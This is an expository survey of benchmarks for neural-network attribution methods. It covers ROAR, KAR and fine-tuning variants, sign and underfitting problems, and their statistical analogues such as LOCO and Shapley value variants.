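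The step also takes three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10 on one RTX 3090 graphics processor, in addition to the retraining time. It requires a diffusion model suited to the data, which is a considerable demand for anything beyond small images and tables.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* objects to generative models because the experimenter loses exact control of the removal, and that objection applies here too. Suppose an attribution map correctly identifies the strokes that distinguish a handwritten 8 from a 3, and subtracting the map makes them faint. The diffusion model has learned what digits look like, so it might erase the faint strokes completely or draw them in again. The retrained network's accuracy would then depend partly on what the diffusion model did, and the benchmark would count that effect for or against the attribution method.

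## Negative scores and the move from removing to keeping in 2025

Smoothness helps explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well on ROAR, but not why the basic methods did worse than random removal. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (posted in November 2025 and published at AAAI in 2026), Yi Cai, Thibaud Ardoin, Mayank Gulati and Gerhard Wunder argue that ROAR underrates the basic methods because it removes features with strongly negative scores last.

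### What stays in the image

An attribution method does well on ROAR only if the features it leaves in place contain almost no information about the label. Cai and colleagues point out that this standard assumes the original model learned to use every useful feature in the data, which training does not guarantee. A retrained model can switch to a useful feature that the original model ignored, as the retrained decision stump did.

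Negative scores cause a further problem. Suppose an image has ten pixels, with scores of +5, +2, −6 and seven values near zero. ROAR removes the +5 pixel first and the −6 pixel last, so the pixel that affected the output most is the only one left when 90% have been removed.

Pixels with negative scores often lie on the object itself. Cai and colleagues show MNIST digits scored by Integrated Gradients, in which negative pixels count as evidence against the correct digit. The negative pixels of a handwritten 7 form a 1, and those of a 9 form a 4.

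The explanation fits Hooker and colleagues' 2019 finding that the basic methods fell further behind random removal as the share of removed pixels grew. As more pixels are removed, strongly negative pixels also make up a larger share of those left.

### How evidence for a rival class reveals the true one

Cai and colleagues call a set of features secondary evidence for a class if it is informative about that class, but less informative than the class's primary evidence, and less informative than it is about a rival class. Stripes, for example, may be secondary evidence for "cat" and primary evidence for "tiger". In a photograph of a cat, the stripes can get a negative score because they make "tiger" more likely. In a photograph of a tiger, they get a high score. ROAR then removes the stripes from the tiger photographs and leaves them in the cat photographs.

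Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show cats. Stripes are visible in 100 photographs, 30 of cats and 70 of tigers:

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with stripes | 100 | 30 |
| Share of these that show cats | 30% | 100% |
| Photographs without stripes | 900 | 970 |
| Share of these that show cats | 7.8% | 7.2% |

Let $\gamma$ be the share of photographs that show cats, $p$ the share with stripes, and $\alpha$ the share of striped photographs that show cats. Let $h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $q$. The mutual information between the stripes and the label "cat" is

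$$I_{\text{before}} = h(\gamma) - p\,h(\alpha) - (1-p)\,h\!\left(\frac{\gamma-\alpha p}{1-p}\right)$$

$$I_{\text{after}} = h(\gamma) - (1-\alpha p)\,h\!\left(\frac{\gamma-\alpha p}{1-\alpha p}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, $p = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the first formula gives 0.469 − 0.088 − 0.355 = 0.026 bits and the second gives 0.469 − 0.363 = 0.106 bits. Removing the stripes from the tigers makes stripes four times as informative about cats. The middle term disappears from the second formula because a photograph that still has stripes is now certain to show a cat.

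The paper's first theorem states that secondary evidence always gains information about the true class in this way. Cai and colleagues present it as an extension of "information swapping", a problem that Lundberg and colleagues raised in 2020 for two-class tasks.

The theorem is too general, because its proof uses an approximation that is accurate only if few images outside the true class contain the feature. Suppose there are three equally common classes, and a feature appears in 10% of the images of the true class, 90% of the rival's and none of the third's. Removing the feature from the rival's images lowers the information it gives about the true class from about 0.10 to 0.05 bits, because the feature was strong evidence against the true class and is now absent from nearly every image. Removal always increases this information if the feature is more common in the true class than in the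 other classes combined. The stripes meet this condition, since they appear in 30% of the cat photographs and 7.8% of the others.

The sign problem is closely related to class information leakage, because in both cases the retrained model learns the class from which features the attribution method removes. For example, the word "and" came to indicate a negative film review because the test masked it only in positive reviews. But hiding the mask would not solve the sign problem. Even if perfect infilling replaced the tigers' stripes with plain fur, stripes would still appear only on cats.

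### How softmax makes a helpful feature negative

Cai and colleagues show that a good attribution method should sometimes give negative scores to parts of the correct object. A classifier usually ends with a softmax function, which turns the raw class scores $o_k$ into probabilities by dividing each $e^{o_k}$ by the sum of these terms over all classes. A feature that raises the true class's raw score can therefore lower its probability if it raises another class's score more.

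Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, tigers and dogs. Without the stripes, a photograph of a cat has raw scores of 3, 1 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1+e^1} = 79\%$$

The stripes add 1 to the score for "cat", 2 to the score for "tiger" and nothing to the score for "dog". The probability of "cat" becomes

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^3+e^1} = 71\%$$

The stripes supported "cat" and the classifier still chooses it, but an explanation of the probability correctly gives them a negative score. In general, this happens if a feature adds $\xi_y > 0$ to the raw score of the true class $y$ and

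$$e^{\xi_y} < \mathbb{E}_{k\neq y}\big[e^{\xi_k}\big]$$

where $\xi_k$ is what the feature adds to the score of another class $k$, and the average weights the other classes by their probabilities without the feature. In the example, $e^1$ is 2.7, and the average of $e^2$ and $e^0$ is 4.2. The paper calls such a feature a weak positive contributor.

Explaining the raw score instead of the probability would avoid this kind of negative score, but it would not help with features that lower the raw score of the true class.

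Both theorems concern the effect of a feature being present or absent, so they suit Integrated Gradients better than the plain gradient. A pixel with a negative gradient is not necessarily evidence for a rival class, as the example of the dark ball on a bright background showed. Negative pixels in a gradient map can still be highly relevant, so ROAR leaves useful information behind there too, but the example of cats and tigers does not explain why.

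### Ranking by size, or keeping instead of removing

The most direct remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues call this version |ROAR|. In the ten-pixel example, it removes the −6 pixel first. On photographs of cats and tigers, it removes the stripes from both. However, it is still vulnerable to redundancy.

They prefer KAR, which they call KEAR, with the signs left in the ranking, so that strongly negative features are removed first. They say ROAR tests whether an attribution method has found all the features relevant to the task, while KAR tests whether the features it ranks highest are influential. The second requirement is weaker. If two columns of a table are identical and the model uses only one, a method that finds that one passes KAR but can fail ROAR.

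### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

Cai and colleagues also wanted a test that requires less computation. Their first variant, keep and fine-tune (KAFT), starts from the original network's weights instead of random ones and continues training on modified copies of only 20% of the training images.

The second variant, KAFT-C, updates only the classification head, which is the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn an image into more abstract features, which the head uses to choose a class. If an attribution method has kept the pixels that matter to the original network, the earlier layers should still extract useful features from them, and the updated head should be able to use those features. Freezing the earlier layers also keeps the tested network closer to the one the attribution maps explain.

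KAFT-C needs attribution maps for only 10% of the training images. The paper describes it as 100 times as fast as full retraining, which assumes a tenth of the images and a tenth of the epochs (passes through the training data). In the experiments, KAFT-C used 10 epochs, while full training took 30 on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL-10, another collection of small photographs. Full training therefore processed 30, 80 and 300 times as many images, respectively.

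A companion test, |RAFT-C|, removes the features with the largest absolute scores, then fine-tunes the head. A good attribution method should produce high accuracy in KAFT-C and low accuracy in |RAFT-C|.

### Results on small images

Cai and colleagues compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three datasets, with a different convolutional network for each. These are the accuracies after full retraining on a tenth of the pixels, averaged over five runs. Lower is better for ROAR and higher is better for KAR:

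| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR | 78.62% | 88.93% | 89.30% | 97.02% |
| MNIST, KAR | 78.62% | 94.38% | 97.34% | 98.99% |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.34% | 74.05% | 84.16% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10, KAR | 63.34% | 72.58% | 83.45% | 83.86% |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.19% | 62.16% | 65.85% | 60.66% |
| STL-10, KAR | 60.19% | 60.42% | 62.71% | 71.99% |

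Under ROAR, all three methods do worse than random removal on every dataset, as the basic methods did in 2019. Their order varies, with Integrated Gradients last on MNIST and first on STL-10, where it nearly ties with random removal. Under KAR, Integrated Gradients comes first on all three datasets, followed by SmoothGrad and the gradient. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients leads SmoothGrad by only 0.4 points, less than the spread between runs.

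In their appendix, Cai and colleagues suggest that ROAR is still useful alongside KAR. If the signs are right, the most positive pixels should support the correct class better than the most negative ones, so KAR accuracy should be higher than ROAR accuracy. This is the same comparison as DiffROAR, but with signed scores. KAR accuracy is higher for Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, by 2, 4 and 11 points, but for the gradient and SmoothGrad it is higher only on MNIST.

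Fine-tuning gives the same order of methods as full retraining. These are the results for keeping a tenth of the pixels on CIFAR-10:

| Training after the modification | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network (KAR) | 63.34% | 72.58% | 83.45% | 83.86% |
| Original network, all layers (KAFT) | 42.17% | 46.35% | 62.52% | 69.99% |
| Original network, head only (KAFT-C) | 19.12% | 19.81% | 23.89% | 31.57% |

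The shorter tests also separate Integrated Gradients from SmoothGrad more clearly. But in the random column, accuracy is much lower without full retraining. A new network classifies 63% of the images correctly from a random tenth of the pixels, while the original network with a new head classifies 19% correctly. The pixels contain the same information in both cases, so much of the loss must come from frozen layers that cannot adapt to the modified images.

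The loss is larger still on ImageNet. When only a random tenth of the pixels is kept, a ResNet-50 with a newly tuned head reaches 12.98% accuracy. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with it. The set-ups differ somewhat, but tuning the head evidently recovers only a small part of the accuracy that full retraining does. KAFT-C therefore brings back much of the distribution shift that ROAR was designed to remove.

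The removal test is less favourable to Integrated Gradients than KAFT-C is. With 90% of the pixels removed on CIFAR-10, none of the three methods beats random removal in |RAFT-C|. On MNIST, accuracy after removal with Integrated Gradients is 11.35% in every run, which is exactly the share of 1s in the test set. The fine-tuned network had probably learned to predict "1" for every image.

### Integrated Gradients on two ImageNet networks

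For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| on ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a vision transformer. They added gradient times input and two variants of Integrated Gradients: Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds random noise to the images along the path from the baseline to the input.

They summarise each method by the gap between its KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| accuracies, averaged over removal levels from 0% to 90%. A random ranking would score zero:

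| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients does well on ResNet-50 but much worse on Swin-T, where its curves stay close to those of random removal. It still has a small advantage over random selection in the keeping test, with 52.03% accuracy against 45.39% when half of the pixels are kept. When half are removed instead, it does slightly worse than random.

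Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is a long plateau between the baseline and the image, where the output barely changes. Most of the gradients that Integrated Gradients averages would then come from the plateau and carry little information. This fits its scores, which are similar to those of gradient times input, a method that uses the gradient at only one point.

The second is cancellation between features. Their example is the function $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. The two features are equal along the straight path from baseline to input, so the gradient there is zero and both features score zero. Yet changing either feature alone from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

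They argue that averaging over other paths would reveal such features, and that this explains why adding noise helps, but in their example the average is still zero. A path that changes $x_1$ first gives $x_1$ a score of +1 and $x_2$ a score of −1, and a path that changes $x_2$ first gives the opposite scores. Adding noise around the straight path also gives an average of zero. The improvement on Swin-T is real, but this kind of cancellation does not explain it.

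Some methods that ROAR had rated below random also score below random when pixels are kept. With half of the pixels kept on ResNet-50, accuracy is 38.11% for a random half, 32.43% for the gradient and 31.85% for SmoothGrad. When |RAFT-C| removes half of the pixels by the size of their scores, SmoothGrad does better than Integrated Gradients because it leaves a lower accuracy, 18.51% compared with 20.94%.

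The contrast probably arises because KAFT-C uses signed scores, which put about half of a gradient map's relevant pixels at the bottom of the ranking. Keeping the pixels with the largest absolute gradients would be a fairer test of these methods. The paper lists such a variant, |KAFT-C|, but gives no results for it.

### How much the sign explains

The 2019 experiments already included a test of the sign explanation, because they squared some maps, which removes the signs before ranking. Squaring moved the basic methods from slightly worse than random removal to slightly better. Signs can therefore explain much of why these methods did worse than random, but not why they did only slightly better after the signs were removed.

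Results from DiffROAR support the same conclusion. It ranks pixels by the size of their gradients, which avoids the sign problem, yet the gradients of ordinary ResNets still often scored below zero.

Cai and colleagues respond to the 2019 finding that KAR hardly distinguishes attribution methods. They argue that the comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce only positive scores, so for these methods ROAR was in effect |ROAR|. The low accuracies of these two methods widened the range of ROAR results, which made the range of KAR results look narrow. Cai and colleagues do not discuss the squared single maps.

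Hooker and colleagues' figures support this. Among the signed methods, meaning the basic methods and their SmoothGrad versions, ImageNet accuracies with a tenth of the pixels left span 5.5 points in ROAR and 4.1 in KAR. On Birdsnap, the ranges are 17.3 and 12.5 points. KAR is therefore not much worse than ROAR at separating signed methods. But squaring alone had little effect, so the mixture of signs does not explain the wide range of ROAR results.

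### Judging a benchmark by the expected winner

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient, because Integrated Gradients has the best theoretical justification and SmoothGrad reduces noise. They count KAR's agreement with this order as evidence that KAR works, and ROAR's disagreement as evidence of distortion. But the purpose of a benchmark is to find out which method is best, and good theoretical properties do not guarantee that a method's maps are faithful to a particular network.

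When KAFT-C contradicted the expected order on Swin-T, the paper concluded that Integrated Gradients had failed, but when ROAR contradicted it, the paper concluded that ROAR had failed. The proposed mechanism for ROAR's failure gives a reason to treat the two cases differently, and maps for Swin-T often highlighted uninformative parts of the picture. However, judging maps by eye only tests whether they look plausible, and the network may have used those parts.

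The choice of filling also favours Integrated Gradients. The experiments fill removed pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, so its scores measure exactly the change that the test makes. In 2019, when the baseline and the filling differed, Integrated Gradients beat the plain gradient in KAR on all three datasets. SmoothGrad on gradients, however, beat Integrated Gradients narrowly on ImageNet and by wider margins on the other two.

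On MNIST, the baseline may explain why the top and bottom tenths of the pixels each allow an accuracy of at least 97%, compared with 79% for a random tenth. If the baseline is black, as it usually is, the background scores zero and the highest and lowest scores all fall on the strokes of the digit, while a random tenth is mostly empty background. Ranking pixels by brightness, without using the network, might do nearly as well and would be a useful second control.

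Finally, the mask can still reveal the class when pixels are kept, which improves a method's KAR score. Rong and colleagues found that hiding the mask barely changed KAR accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half of the pixels left, but the mask's shape may matter more when only a tenth remain. Fine-tuning only the head limits the problem because the frozen layers cannot learn to detect new shapes, though they may still respond to shapes they already detect, such as the outline of an animal.

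## What a retrained model can say about the original one

An attribution map describes one network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of another. This objection applies to any test that trains a new network, however well the test hides the mask or handles negative scores.

### From a concession to an objection

Hooker and colleagues conceded this difference but considered the test meaningful anyway. Later papers took it more seriously.

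Jain and colleagues call the retrained network a "surrogate" because its training differs substantially from the original's. They warn that results for the surrogate "might not hold for the original model". The change in training data probably matters more than the new random starting weights. Two networks trained on the same intact photographs can both rely on the same features, but ROAR removes the top-ranked features, so the retrained network has to learn from others.

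Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, put the contrast in terms of what each test measures. The deletion test measures a particular model, while ROAR is more an indication of how well an attribution method finds the key features of the dataset. They ran both tests on MNIST digits to compare baselines for attribution methods. Their own baseline comes from an image generator. To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the generator draws a realistic 6 that is as close as possible to the original 0. Higher scores are better in both tests:

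| Method and baseline | Deletion test | ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, all zeros | 0.889 | 0.176 |
| Integrated Gradients, nearest training image of the other class | 1.098 | 0.295 |
| Integrated Gradients, generated image | 1.263 | 0.249 |
| Occlusion, all zeros | 0.877 | 0.196 |
| Occlusion, nearest training image of the other class | 1.019 | 0.303 |
| Occlusion, generated image | 1.114 | 0.327 |

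Both tests give low scores to the all-zero baseline, but a different combination comes first in each. Integrated Gradients with a generated baseline ranks first of ten combinations in the deletion test and sixth in ROAR. Over all ten, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.50. Part of the mismatch may come from the difference between model and data, and part from the distribution shift in the deletion test.

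In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen and colleagues state that a test that retrains the model can evaluate only an architecture, not a specific model. They suggest using their confidence intervals to judge what to expect from a single model. For Integrated Gradients on RoBERTa, the interval for the RACU score runs from 33% to 38% on IMDB (film reviews), but from −77% to −10% on bAbI-3 (artificial texts).

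These intervals probably understate the uncertainty about a single model, because they describe an average over five runs. More runs would narrow them, but individual models would vary as much as before. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's average accuracy on the intact texts was 81%, with an interval from 61% to 88%, so even without masking, networks with the same architecture and training data had evidently learned the task to different degrees.

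*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* gives a general reason for the mismatch, which is that an attribution reflects what a model has learned, while retraining measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data. Besides redundancy, the paper names underfitting as a cause of this gap, because an underfitted model fails to use features that would have improved its predictions.

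### A model that learned the weaker feature

Underfitting can make ROAR give the wrong explanation a better score. Suppose a classifier must distinguish two equally common bird species using two features. Feature A, the background colour, predicts the species correctly 80% of the time, and feature B, the beak shape, 95% of the time. The colour was easier to learn, so the original model uses only A and is 80% accurate.

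Suppose the original model relies more on feature A than on feature B. A faithful attribution method ranks A first, so ROAR removes A from every photograph, and the retrained model learns B and reaches 95% accuracy. An unfaithful method ranks B first, so ROAR removes B, and the retrained model learns A and reaches 80%. Because ROAR counts lower accuracy as better, it rates the unfaithful method higher.

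The faithful method also does worse than a random ranking, which removes A from half of the photographs and B from the other half. A new model that uses whichever feature is left has an average accuracy of 87.5%.

These are the results of four tests on the same example. Lower accuracy is better in the first two and higher accuracy in the last two:

| Test | A ranked first (faithful) | B ranked first (unfaithful) | Random ranking | Winner |
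|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test | 50% | 80% | 65% | Faithful |
| ROAR | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | Unfaithful |
| KAR | 80% | 95% | 87.5% | Unfaithful |
| KAFT-C | 80% | 50% | 65% | Faithful |

KAR fails too, although Cai and colleagues argue that keeping features shifts the focus towards the model's behaviour. Keeping only B lets a new model learn the feature that the original ignored. Recomputing the scores after each round, as in Recursive ROAR, would not help, because the first round already damages the faithful method's score.

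The KAFT-C result depends on the original model's frozen layers passing on no information about the beak. If they pass it on but the old last layer gave it no weight, the new last layer could use it. The KAFT-C result would then move towards the KAR result.

In this example, removing B destroys more information about the species than removing A, because B contains 0.71 bits of it and A contains 0.28. ROAR measures this difference correctly, but it is a mistake to treat the difference as a fact about the original model.

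Hooker and colleagues make this mistake when they infer from a fall in accuracy that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. Removing B lowers accuracy more than random removal does, even though the original model ignored B. They implicitly assume that the original model already used whatever a new model of the same architecture could learn from the data.

Hooker and colleagues recommend masking a decision stump's unused inputs before any retraining, and the same approach would work here. If B were blank from the start, removing A would lower accuracy to 50% and the faithful method would score higher. But the experimenter would first have to know that the network doesn't use B, which is the kind of fact attribution is supposed to reveal. With a decision stump, the experimenter can see directly which feature it uses.

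In the example, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% when A is removed, which is one warning sign. Nothing this extreme happened in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

A less extreme case can produce the same error without the warning sign of a retrained network outperforming the original. Suppose a network reaches 90% accuracy by combining features C and D, each of which allows only 60% on its own. It ignores a third feature, E, which would allow 80% on its own. A faithful method ranks C and D first. After both are removed, only E is left, and a new network reaches 80%. Removing two features at random leaves C, D or E equally often, so accuracy averages 67%. Accuracy falls less with the faithful method, so the benchmark again scores it worse than random.

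### The case for testing a new model

These examples don't show how often the problem occurs. A typical attribution method seems unlikely to produce the unfaithful ranking. A gradient is computed from the network, the image and the class. If the network's output does not depend on the beak, the gradient with respect to the beak is zero, and nothing else available to the method would identify the beak as useful. A method that consistently finds informative features therefore probably relies on the network to find them.

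By this argument, a good ROAR result is stronger evidence than a poor one. Madsen and colleagues interpret results from the original ROAR in a similar way. If accuracy falls below the random baseline, they conclude that the attribution method is faithful to some degree; otherwise, they consider its faithfulness unknown.

However, a method can find informative pixels without using the original network. For example, an object detector could outline the bird in every photograph. Removing the outlined area would lower a new network's accuracy considerably, even if the original network had used only the background. An attribution method that tends to highlight large central objects could score well for the same reason. Beating random removal is therefore stronger evidence that a method reflects the original network if controls that ignore the network, but remove regions of similar shape and position,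 don't also beat random removal.

Another defence is that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar things. Jain and colleagues' deletion test on a vision transformer supports this. The explanation from a copy with a different random initialization ranked second only to the network's own, so the two transformers had much in common but were not interchangeable.

The experiment gives only limited support to ROAR, because both transformers learned from intact photographs. Two networks that rely more on background colour than on beak shape are similar in that respect only while both features are available. Once ROAR has removed the colour, the new network cannot use it. The defence is better suited to features further down the ranking, where many of the features the original network had are still available to the new one.

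### Refitting in statistics

Statisticians also measure importance by removing a variable and fitting a new model, but usually to learn about the data. Lei and colleagues proposed a general version, leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). A covariate is an input variable. LOCO works as follows:

1. Fit a model to one part of the data, using all the variables.
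2. Fit it again to the same part without variable $j$.
3. Compare the errors of the two models on new data. The increase in error is the importance of variable $j$.

*Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) writes the estimate as

$$\mathrm{VI}_X = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(Y_i, \hat f_{-X}(Z_i)\big) - L\big(Y_i, \hat f(X_i,Z_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $X$ is the variable in question, $Z$ stands for the others, $Y$ is the outcome and $L$ measures the error of a prediction. The model $\hat f$ uses all the variables and $\hat f_{-X}$ does without $X$. The paper describes LOCO as an extension of the classical $R^2$, the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression explains.

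Lei and colleagues wanted a measure that stays meaningful even if the fitted model is wrong, so they did not try to describe the inner workings of one model. The objection to ROAR is therefore much weaker against LOCO.

Unlike ROAR, which removes different pixels from each image, LOCO drops the same column from every row, so the pattern of removal cannot reveal the label. LOCO also uses the change in error as the importance score, while ROAR uses the change in accuracy to evaluate scores produced by a separate attribution method.

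In the bird example, if the first model used both features well, LOCO would give A an importance of zero and B an importance of 15 percentage points. If the first model had learned only A, dropping A and retraining would reduce the error by 15 points. The statistician could infer from this negative importance that the first model had missed something.

LOCO would be impractical for photographs. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and dropping any one of them would make no measurable difference because its neighbours contain nearly the same information. ROAR can detect an effect because it removes thousands of pixels at once, but it needs a ranking to decide which ones to remove.

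### What refitting adds to a coefficient

The main alternative to refitting is to shuffle a variable's values and keep the same model. The statisticians Giles Hooker, Mentch and Zhou compare the two in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. For a linear regression fitted by least squares, the comparison can be exact. Let $\hat\beta_j$ be the coefficient of variable $j$. On the data used for fitting, shuffling the variable increases the total squared error by an average of

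$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the variable's mean. If the statistician drops the variable and refits, the other coefficients change to make up for the part of $x_j$ that the other variables can predict. Only the unpredictable part is lost, so the squared error increases by

$$\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\hat x_{ij})^2$$

where $\hat x_{ij}$ is the best linear prediction of $x_{ij}$ from the other variables.

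Suppose a model has two variables with a correlation of 0.9. Each explains 81% of the other's variation, leaving 19% unexplained. Shuffling one variable gives it an importance of 2 units, while refitting the model without it gives 0.19, less than a tenth as much. If the correlation were perfect, refitting would give zero.

For variables with the same spread, the importance from shuffling depends only on the coefficients, which are a property of the fitted model. The importance from refitting also depends on how well the other variables can replace the removed one, which is a property of the data. The deletion test and ROAR differ in much the same way.

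Statisticians are still looking for ways to keep the original model without giving it unrealistic inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three methods that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One of them, conditional model reliance, replaces a variable's values only with ones that are plausible given the other variables. The idea is similar to ROAD's.

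### True to the model or true to the data

A similar dispute concerns Shapley values, the scores that SHAP computes by adding each feature to sets of known ones. The result depends on what happens to the features that are still unknown. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two answers:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

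Here $S$ is the set of known features. The observational version, on the left, draws the unknown features from cases with similar known features. The interventional version fixes the known features and ignores their correlations with the rest.

The test model is $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, where each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the input to explain is $(1,1,1)$. The interventional Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3, the same as the coefficients. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, the observational values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. The values for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are closer together because each feature helps predict the other.

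The observational version can even give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from four measurements, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not one of the four. Its interventional values were zero, but its observational values were substantial because it correlates with waist circumference and other measurements.

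Chen and colleagues argue that the right version of Shapley values depends on the application. A bank customer whose loan application fails wants to know what affected the bank's model. For this case, they ranked each applicant's features by both versions and replaced the top features with their averages. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is replaced with its average.

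A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response is interested in the data rather than in a particular model. One experiment tested this case with real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a drug response simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes, so the correct answer was known. The model was a Lasso, a regression whose L1 penalty tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the Lasso had dropped.

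For a user like the biologist, ROAR's dependence on the data is an advantage. If an attribution method identifies genes whose removal prevents any new model from predicting the response, those genes are worth studying, regardless of which ones the first model used. Chen and colleagues still consider being true to the model the best choice for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies the distinction when comparing the two versions in a fairness test on US census data.

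ROAR depends more on the data than observational Shapley values do. In the bird example, suppose each feature is +1 for one species and −1 for the other, the features' errors are independent, and the model's output equals A. For a bird with both features at +1, the observational values are 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. B gets some credit because it agrees with A 77% of the time, but A still ranks first because these values explain the model's output. ROAR measures how well a new model predicts the true label, so it rewards a method for ranking B first.

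Sarpong and Commey (2026) still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, and they list the computation it requires as its main limitation. But if faithfulness concerns what the original model does, testing a retrained one is at least as serious a limitation.

Madsen and colleagues also describe a test by Bastings and colleagues that uses only the original model. The experimenter adds an artificial shortcut to a text dataset, such as a word that reveals the label, trains a model on it, and verifies that the model uses the shortcut. A faithful attribution method should then rank that word near the top. Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid of the alternatives they reviewed, but point out that a model may behave very differently on texts without the shortcut.
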